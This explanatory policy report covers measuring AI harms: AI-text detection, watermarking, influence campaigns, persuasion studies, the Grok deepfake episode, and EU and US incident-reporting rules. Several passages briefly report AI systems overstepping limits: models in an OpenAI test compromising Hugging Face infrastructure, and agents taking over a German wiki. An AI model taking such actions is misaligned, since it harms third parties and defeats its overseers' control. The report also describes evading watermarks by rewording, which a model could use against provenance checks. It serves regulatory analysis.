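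Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on about 2.4 million social media posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share of posts it attributed to AI rose from 1.8% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1% to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The early figures predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly false alarms, so about half of Reddit's 2.5% could also be error. The increases on Medium and Quora are far too large for false alarms to explain.

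Videos are harder to count automatically. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), researchers examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland, and judged by eye which ones were synthetic. This design measures what people see when they search, rather than everything on the platform. But human judges will miss more fakes as the fakes improve.

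### Fake reviews after new models

AI's effect on reviews can also be estimated without detectors. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for sudden changes in 13.8 million reviews on the website Trustpilot when OpenAI released a model or cut its prices in 2023 and 2024. They compared unverified reviews with verified ones, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience. If the share of one-star reviews rose from 20% to 22% among unverified reviews and from 10% to 11% among verified ones, they would attribute the extra percentage point among unverified reviews to the release or price cut.

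In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models drove the effect, and price cuts had little influence. This makes sense because reviews were already very cheap to write. At about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) per review, the hotel owner's 4,000 fake reviews would have cost about $1.60 in output charges in March 2023 and $0.48 with a newer model in July 2024.

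Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies use AI to write reviews attacking competitors. The data fit that explanation but do not identify who wrote the reviews. A better chatbot might also make it easier for real customers to write complaints when it comes out. Fake positive reviews may be underrepresented, because Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake and the researchers saw only the rest. They therefore do not estimate what share of all reviews is AI-generated.

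### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark makes AI text easier to detect because the provider adds a hidden pattern while the model is writing. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into a green half and a red half at every step, and the model slightly favors green ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. If g of a text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

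z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Human writing should contain about as many green tokens as red ones. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the z-score is 5.7. A human text would have a z-score above 4 only about three times in 100,000, so this test can have far fewer false alarms than an ordinary detector.

If someone rewords the text until only 116 tokens are green, z falls to 2.3, which is too low for a confident accusation. Short texts contain too few tokens for a reliable count, and a factual sentence may leave the model little choice of words. A person who runs an openly available model can also switch the watermark off. Google has built watermarks into its own models' text and images, but a file without them may still be AI-generated.

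Provenance records document where a file came from. A camera or an AI program attaches a digital signature to the file, and editing software can add signed entries. In the most widely used system, Content Credentials, anyone can check whether the record still matches the file. A newspaper could use the record to show that a photograph came from its photographer's camera.

Content Credentials, which record a file's origin, can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a platform compresses the file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a description they had to click to open. A valid signature can also mislead, since a camera will sign a photo of a fake image on a screen.

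### Networks of accounts

If the parking company hired people to write the hundred comments, neither method would expose it, but account-network analysis might. This analysis looks for signs that one operator controls accounts that appear to belong to separate people. The accounts may have been created on the same day, share the same links or post only during one country's working hours. In one network that OpenAI traced to China, the only replies to a post often came from the network's own accounts.

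Coincidences can cause false alarms here too. Suppose each user of a platform shares 10 of the day's 1,000 popular links at random. The chance that two particular users have exactly five links in common is less than one in 100 million. But a million users form about 500 billion pairs, so nearly 4,000 innocent pairs would still match. Real users do not choose at random, so fans of the same band or members of the same union will match far more often.

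AI also makes networks of fake accounts harder to spot. These accounts used to repeat themselves, which helped investigators find them, but *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that AI has eroded this advantage. A model can give every account its own style and opinions. Platforms can still compare the accounts' devices and internet addresses, but outside researchers usually cannot.

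Testing detection methods on realistic accounts is also difficult. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) criticizes existing datasets for relying on text that researchers generated under controlled conditions. One alternative is to collect posts from real AI accounts exposed by obvious mistakes, such as posting a chatbot's refusal. But a method that catches these carelessly run accounts may miss better-run ones.

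### The reach of known campaigns

AI companies can see what their users ask for, and some publish reports on the influence campaigns they shut down. These reports include details that no outsider could obtain, but they cover only campaigns that the company detected and chose to describe. They also omit operators who run open models on their own computers.

OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity confined to one platform, to 6, for the greatest impact. None of the five campaigns it described in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). A later campaign, Newstop Africa, had only 172 followers on X. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no evidence that other people had shared them or that news outlets had cited them.

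Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026 reached further. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

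The Iranian operation invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names, and one of those outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. The articles probably did better because the outlets already had audiences, although a follower count does not show how many people read them.

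It is unclear how much AI contributed to this reach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5, the highest rating it had given any campaign it disrupted. Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and the center's employees seem to have produced much of its published research themselves. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age."

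### Experiments on persuasion

A campaign may reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind. Experiments can measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to different messages. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025), voters talked to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Similar conversations before elections in Canada and Poland shifted opposing voters by about 10 points.

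Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 AI models were on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in the UK. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. A conversation with a model changed opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a written message did. The models persuaded best when they presented many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

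These experiments show what can happen when people agree to a conversation, but a covert campaign first has to get their attention. If one voter in 200 had a conversation that moved them by 4 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.02 points. Participants in the election experiments also knew they were talking to AI, so the results do not measure the effect of an AI pretending to be human.

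In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counselor. A draft of the study reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. After an outcry over the deception, the researchers did not publish the study, so the result is hard to check. It also may not apply to most social media users, who, unlike people in that forum, have not asked to hear opposing arguments.

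Persuasion can also be useful. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), the researcher David Rand discussed evidence that talking to a chatbot can lastingly weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories.

### Whether AI personas change the problem

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people already had access to more false claims than they could read, so a larger supply would not necessarily find a larger audience. Most of the campaigns in OpenAI's reports fit this argument. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that AI has let influence campaigns produce content faster and at a larger scale, whereas researchers had expected it to make the campaigns more sophisticated.

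Lower production costs can help a propagandist even if AI doesn't make the articles more persuasive. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

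People who worry about organized AI personas have in mind a different kind of campaign, which may not need to win any argument if it can make an opinion look popular. AI agents can remember earlier conversations, respond to individuals and coordinate for months. Suppose 60 residents regularly discuss the bus lane in a local forum, and 40 of them support it. If 100 invented residents join and oppose it, supporters will appear outnumbered three to one. Each persona could have few followers and receive few likes, so the campaign might look like a failure on a measure of reach such as the Breakout Scale.

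The known campaigns are only weak evidence that networks of convincing personas are rare, because such networks would be the hardest to discover. But the difficulty of discovering them is not evidence that they are common. A platform could randomly sample active accounts in a local forum and use its internal data to check how many share an operator. It could then estimate what fraction of the comments users see comes from those accounts.

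### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit other people's photos with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many users replied to pictures of women and told Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them, unlike images made in private apps.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualized images of women.

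The two shares, 65% and 41%, differ far more than chance would explain, since sampling error would shift the campaign group's 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because the newspaper counted only images of women. The figure for children is less precise because it corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it about 20% too high or too low. The campaign group did not examine users' instructions, so its total may include images of invented people and of adults who had consented.

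On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Several days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues, and 45 of 55 requests still produced sexualized images.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, as did California's attorney general on January 14 and the European Commission, under the Digital Services Act, on January 26. By then, Grok had posted millions of the images.

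### The EU ban on intimate deepfakes

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban such systems. Governments added a ban to their negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

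*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban prevents providers from marketing a system intended for making such material. They also may not market a general image generator that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make it, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate precautions, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output or acting on reports of misuse. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so producing an image by accident is not a violation.

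The ban would not cover many of the images that caused the Grok scandal, because it excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. A fake picture of a real woman in an opaque bikini seems to fall outside it, though privacy laws may still apply. The scope is narrow partly because of concerns about free expression, which have also led to lawsuits against American deepfake laws.

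Because X is a very large platform, the Commission itself will supervise how the AI Act applies to Grok there. Its consultation on draft guidelines for the EU ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent runs until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Nine of the ten leading "nudification" websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

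One afternoon is too short to judge the ban. A better test would compare visits from the EU with visits from elsewhere over the following months. If EU visits fell by 60% and other visits by 10%, the ban probably caused most of the EU decline. But visits do not measure how many images people make, and some users might hide their location or switch to models on their own computers.

### Labels under Article 50

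Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers to disclose some uses of AI. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can read, which could be a watermark or a signed record. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Ordinary editing aids that do not substantially change the user's material are exempt.

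Deployers have to disclose deep fakes. In obvious satire or art, they can do this in a way that does not spoil the work. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties began on August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were on the market by then had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A provider that fails to do so risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the ban on intimate deepfakes is €35 million or 7%.

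Duties to label and watermark AI-generated content work best for people who do not intend to deceive. An Iranian agent who has invented seven journalists will not label their articles, and may rewrite the text to remove a watermark. Unlabelled fakes could become more convincing if people start to assume that everything without a label is genuine.

Marks could still help a review site find some of the hotel owner's 4,000 fake reviews, if he copied them straight from a chatbot. But a real guest's complaint would have the same mark if she had asked that chatbot to improve it, so the site would need to check which reviewers had stayed at the hotel.

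## Reporting duties and the regulator's choices

A review site can check its guests' bookings at any time, but a regulator depends heavily on what companies are required to report. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to monitor those systems after release and report serious incidents. These duties have had little practical effect so far. Even when they have more effect, they will cover few speech restrictions and very little inauthentic content.

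### Monitoring plans and serious incidents

Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyze data on how its high-risk system performs throughout the system's lifetime, though the provider does not have to publish its findings. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to prescribe a template for this plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

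Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

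According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement," which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

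The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. This authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect them. Some providers will report to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly those that built the system on their own general-purpose model or whose system is part of a very large online platform. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

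The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, as when a program misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. Harm from a use that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen does not count.

This test is harder to apply to harms that are visible only in statistics. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls raises the death rate among callers from 10 to 12 per 1,000. The software has caused one in six of the deaths, but each person who died would probably have died anyway. A provider that applied the draft's test to one death at a time might report none of them. The Act's own phrase, "reasonable likelihood," could set a lower threshold.

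Discrimination raises a similar problem. The Act does not say that a breach of fundamental rights has to be serious, but the draft guidance limits reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale." One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Wrongly rejecting one widow with a foreign pension would not qualify, so someone would have to discover a pattern of such rejections before the duty to report arose. The draft also sets no numerical threshold for "large scale," so a provider could argue that 150 widows among 100,000 claimants are too few.

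### Which harms providers would have to report

The table applies Article 73 to examples of the four harms, assuming that the high-risk rules are fully in force.

| Example | Report under Article 73? | Other EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi drags a pedestrian | No, because the Act leaves cars to vehicle law | Vehicle safety law |
| A scan reader misses a stroke | No, unless it also breaches fundamental rights on a large scale | Medical device law |
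| Emergency-call software ranks a dying caller too low | Yes, within 10 days | Product liability |
| A teenager dies by suicide after months of chatbot conversations | Usually not, because a general chatbot is not high-risk | Article 55, if the model is among the largest |
| Hiring or benefits software rejects one group far too often | Yes, if the scale is large enough | Discrimination law |
| A platform's filter deletes lawful posts | No | Digital Services Act |
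| A hotel owner publishes 4,000 fake reviews | No | Consumer law; Article 50 on labels |
| An app makes sexual images of a real person without consent | No | The AI Act's ban on such systems |

Most inauthentic content would fall outside Article 73 because image generators and chatbots are not high-risk in themselves. One exception is systems intended to influence how people vote, which the Act lists as high-risk. A company that built software to pose as voters before a referendum would therefore have to report its own deception, which it is very unlikely to do.

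Article 73 also covers fewer safety hazards than its wording suggests. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same excluded group as cars, although the Commission must add similar monitoring and reporting duties to machinery law by August 2028. Toys and elevators remain covered. The exclusions spare companies from reporting the same injury twice, but a regulator that wants an overview of AI hazards must combine files from several authorities.

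### The gap before December 2027

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most of the duties that come with that classification. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which belong to a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists both as in force since August 2, 2026.

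It is hard to find a provider that has to comply with either article yet. Both concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply yet. The requirements that a provider's monitoring is supposed to check are also postponed, as is the deployer's duty to tell the provider about incidents.

A transitional rule, Article 111, widens the gap. It exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a résumé screener released today seems to have no reporting duty now, and might never have one if it doesn't significantly change the design. It could even keep selling new copies under the exemption. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, so the benefits agency might not have to report anything about the widows until then. A court could interpret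 the rules differently, and providers can always report voluntarily.

The guidance on Article 73 is also not known to be final. The Act required it by August 2025, but the Commission published its draft that September and accepted comments until November 7. The final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the July 2026 amendment. By then, only a few countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point. Technical standards are late as well. One, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's research service.

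### Reports about the largest models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their providers must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay." This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. OpenAI has signed the code, which allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A provider could therefore report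 a user's suicide to the AI Office while denying in court that its chatbot was to blame. Signatories must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but they do not have to report them.

Providers of smaller general-purpose models have no comparable duties, according to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Act also does not require them to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build products on their models. If five résumé screeners disfavored the same group because they shared a model, each screener's provider might report its own product, but nobody would have to tell the model's developer.

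Serious harm can also occur before a model is released. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, the company's models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models was already public and another was unreleased, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). TNW reports that OpenAI described the unreleased model as mainly responsible. The AI Act does not apply to testing before release unless the tests take place in real-world conditions, and the duties in Article 55 begin when a model enters the market.

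OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the unreleased model had been the only one involved, Hugging Face could have suffered the same damage, but the case for a legal duty to report it would have been much weaker. MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether the Act should cover models still in testing.

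Companies also have to guess how serious an incident must be before they have to report it. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis doubts that the episode met the legal definition. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

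### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

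Neither law would bring in many reports of the four harms. California's definition covers cases such as injuries from stolen model weights, injuries from a developer's loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, those deaths would not count as a single incident. Neither law covers hiring discrimination, wrongly deleted posts or fake reviews.

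### From a report to a remedy

A regulator that receives a report has to find out whether it is part of a pattern, how common the harm is and what causes it. The regulator can then order a remedy and check whether it worked. Suppose a national emergency service uses software to transcribe calls and rank them by urgency. Over three months, the regulator receives 12 reports of ambulances that arrived too late because the software ranked a call too low.

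The regulator notices in the reports that five of the 12 callers were not native speakers, although such callers make only 10% of emergency calls. If the software treated everyone equally and all groups were equally likely to report delays, five or more of the 12 would be non-native speakers only about 0.4% of the time. This suggests that the software may treat non-native speakers worse, but they might instead be more likely to report delays.

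To find the rate, the regulator needs the number of life-threatening calls from each group as the denominator. It asks clinicians to listen to randomly chosen recordings of such calls, 1,000 from native speakers and 1,000 from other callers. They find that the software ranked 3% of the native speakers' calls and 8% of the other callers' calls too low. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 7 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

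The software may have transcribed accented speech badly, or these callers may have described their symptoms less clearly. The regulator can tell these explanations apart by having people transcribe the same 2,000 calls and running the ranking software on their transcripts. If the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1, transcription errors caused most of it.

Switching the software off would end its errors, but it might delay every ambulance if the service no longer has enough trained staff. A narrower order could require a person to rank every call that the software has trouble transcribing until the provider improves the software. After the update, the clinicians listen to 2,000 new calls and find error rates of 3% and 3.5%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 2 points. The update has removed most of the gap, but the sample is too small to exclude a difference of up to 2 points.

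This sequence would take months, but Article 73 gives the authority seven days to act. The authority's first measure will therefore have to be provisional, such as the extra human check. The table shows what evidence a regulator could use at each step for the four harms.

| Step | Safety hazards | Subgroup discrimination | Speech restrictions | Inauthentic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | Injury and crash reports, users' accounts | Complaints that record group traits | Appeals and complaints | Victims' reports, AI companies' misuse reports |
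| Find a signal | Clusters of similar failures, the reporting ratio | A group's share of complaints | Successful appeals concentrated in one language or topic | A sudden rise in one type of fake, linked accounts |
| Obtain the denominator | Miles, scans or conversations | Decisions about each group | Lawful posts scanned | All posts, images or reviews |
| Investigate the cause | System logs, reruns of the failed case | Decision records, matched applications | Reruns of the filter, matched requests to chatbots | File origins, account data, tests of the suspected tool |
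| Order a remedy | Update, restricted use or recall | New prediction target or human decisions | Better testing and appeals | Safeguards in the tool or withdrawal |
| Check the result | New rate per mile, scan or conversation | New error rates for each group | New random sample of removals | New random sample, including other platforms |

The remedies for speech restrictions are indirect so that the regulator does not decide what people may say. Inauthentic content needs a wider final check than the other harms, because if fake reviews fall by 80% on one site and rise on its competitors, the people who write them may just have moved.

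A regulator needs legal powers as well as statistics to get this evidence. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office demand access to the systems it supervises, inspect a company's premises and order it to keep data. A company that disobeys can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary.

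### Where the evidence conflicts

Different kinds of evidence can suggest opposite conclusions and still both be accurate. Complaints about a filter might double while a random sample shows that its error rate has halved. The sample is the better measure of the error rate, but the complaints are still worth reading because they may concern a new type of mistake that is too rare to appear in the sample.

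A company's own figures can also disagree with an outside count. If the provider of the emergency software reports an error rate of 1% and the clinicians find 3%, the provider may have counted only the calls that drew complaints. Before accusing the provider of hiding errors, the regulator could have both sides review the same 200 recordings. If they agree on those, the difference comes from how each side chose its calls, and if they don't, they are defining errors differently.

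Prevalence is often a poor guide to the severity of harm from inauthentic content. If sexual deepfakes made up one in 100,000 images on a platform, the platform could truthfully call them rare. But if users posted 50 million images a day, 500 of them would be sexual deepfakes, each of which may do lasting harm to a real person. Prevalence figures are useful for comparing platforms or checking a remedy, but a low figure does not justify leaving a victim's report unanswered.

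A quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect the investigation. The draft guidance lists software updates and altered log files among such changes. With software, the provider can usually preserve the evidence easily by saving a copy of the faulty version and its logs before releasing the update.

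Reducing one harm can also increase another. Suppose an update to a chatbot reduces dangerous replies about self-harm from 200 to 80 per million conversations but raises refusals of lawful health questions from 1,000 to 5,000. The update adds about 33 needless refusals for each dangerous reply it prevents. A dangerous reply is worse than a needless refusal, but perhaps not 33 times as bad, and nobody can settle that judgment with statistics. A regulator can at least require the provider to measure both rates, so that it does not present the update as an improvement based on only one.

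### Approval before sale

People who accept that some harms appear only in use still disagree about how to regulate AI. Some favor strict approval before sale, as for high-risk medical devices. Their best argument is that deaths are irreversible. A company also has the strongest reason to produce evidence when it cannot sell its product without it. After release, the regulator has to ask for data, and the company can delay.

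Critics usually reply that approval cannot find harms that do not exist yet, and that delaying a product can also harm people. If stroke-detection software works and would save 50 lives a year, an extra year of testing means 50 more deaths. Approval can also be less strict than it sounds, since the FDA clears most AI medical devices based on their similarity to older products.

Approval works best for products that have one purpose and can kill if they fail, and badly for a chatbot with thousands of uses. A regulator could also grant approval for two years and renew it only if the provider delivers good monitoring data, which would combine the advantages of approval and monitoring.

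### Monitoring first

Stein and colleagues want governments to obtain data on how people use AI and how it affects them. Gailmard and colleagues recommend incident reporting to catch failures that tests miss. The argument for prioritizing monitoring is that it covers real users, including those nobody thought of before release. The benefits agency would probably not have tested its model on widows with foreign pensions, but its records could reveal the problem within a year.

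The main objection is that people have to suffer harm before anyone notices. If a regulator needs k similar reports to recognize a signal, and people report a share s of all cases, then

people harmed before the signal ≈ k ÷ s

If the regulator needs 10 reports and people report 2% of cases, about 500 people will be harmed before it gets them. If people report 20%, the number falls to 50. A rarer harm takes longer to reach these numbers but doesn't change them. Better reporting can therefore prevent a lot of harm, but for a hazard that kills, even 50 victims are far too many.

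Someone must also act on what monitoring finds. Officials may hesitate to withdraw a system that thousands of employers already depend on, and the company may dispute the figures while they decide.

### Liability under existing law

Another view is that courts can already deal with most of these harms. Victims can sue under negligence, product liability and discrimination law, and a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them even without detailed instructions. Unlike monitoring, lawsuits also compensate people, and they can force companies to hand over internal records. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product and make it easier for victims to obtain evidence.

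Liability deters a company only to the extent that the company has to pay. Suppose courts award $5 million for a death, but only one family in 20 sues successfully. The company expects to pay $250,000 per death, so it saves money by rejecting a safeguard that costs $1 million for each death prevented. To raise the expected payment to the full $5 million, courts would have to multiply the award by 20, which they rarely do.

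The weakness is greatest when victims don't know they have been harmed, like the widows in the benefits example. Most people would not hire a lawyer over a deleted post, and the author of a fake review may be impossible to find. Liability can also discourage monitoring, because a company's records of the dangers it finds may become evidence against it. A law could reduce that problem by barring courts from treating a prompt incident report as an admission of fault, much as the EU's code of practice does.

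### Fewer duties

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticizes the AI Act's "overregulation" of high-risk systems and argues that the 2026 amendment mostly delayed the problem instead of fixing it. There is a serious economic case for that view, because compliance has fixed costs that are hardest on small companies. If monitoring and paperwork cost €200,000 a year, a provider with 1,000 customers pays €200 per customer, while one with 20 customers pays €10,000. Some small companies would give up, leaving the market to large ones. Overlapping duties could also produce so many trivial reports that officials miss the important ones.

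The EU has accepted part of this argument. According to the amendment, the burden is heavier than expected, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment also extends simpler rules to companies with up to 750 employees. But regulators can avoid badly designed duties and still collect evidence. A provider could report the number of decisions and errors for each group in a short table, which would cost much less than maintaining hundreds of pages of unread documents.

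Showing that the burden exceeds the benefit is also difficult while the high-risk rules do not apply. Companies can estimate what they will spend, but nobody can count the harms that monitoring would have prevented. The EU could learn more by applying the rules to a few uses first, such as public benefits and emergency calls, and publishing what providers spent and how many faults they found.

### What they disagree about

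Much of this dispute depends on how reversible people think the typical harm is. Someone who has a fatal crash in mind will favor approval, while someone who thinks of a wrongly deleted post may be content with monitoring or lawsuits. Reversibility also depends on how quickly the mistake is corrected. If an agency repays a widow's benefits after a month, there may be little lasting damage, but if it takes two years, she may have lost her home. A platform can restore a post about an election, but that is too late if people have already voted.

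They also disagree about what regulators can do. If an authority receives 20 serious incident reports every working day and each takes one employee three days to handle, it needs 60 people to keep up. Several EU countries have barely begun to set up their authorities. Supporters of fewer duties see this as a reason not to demand reports that nobody will study. Supporters of approval could answer that a regulator with few staff should make companies prove safety in advance, although judging that proof also takes experts. Liability moves much of the work to courts, which also have backlogs.

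The remaining disagreement is about whether companies report honestly and completely. Monitoring depends on this more than approval or liability does, because the provider usually holds both the incident records and the denominator. A regulator can test it by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a provider reports 80 incidents with its software in a year, hospitals separately report 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The provider found 20 of the hospitals' 50 incidents, or 40%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is

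80 × 50 ÷ 20 = 200

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes the lists are independent. If serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, the true total is higher than 200 and the provider's share is below 40%. A share this low would not prove the provider was hiding incidents, because hospitals may never have told it about them. But the regulator would know it could not rely on the provider's count alone. An overlap of 45 out of 50, however, would be a good reason to ask for fewer inspections.
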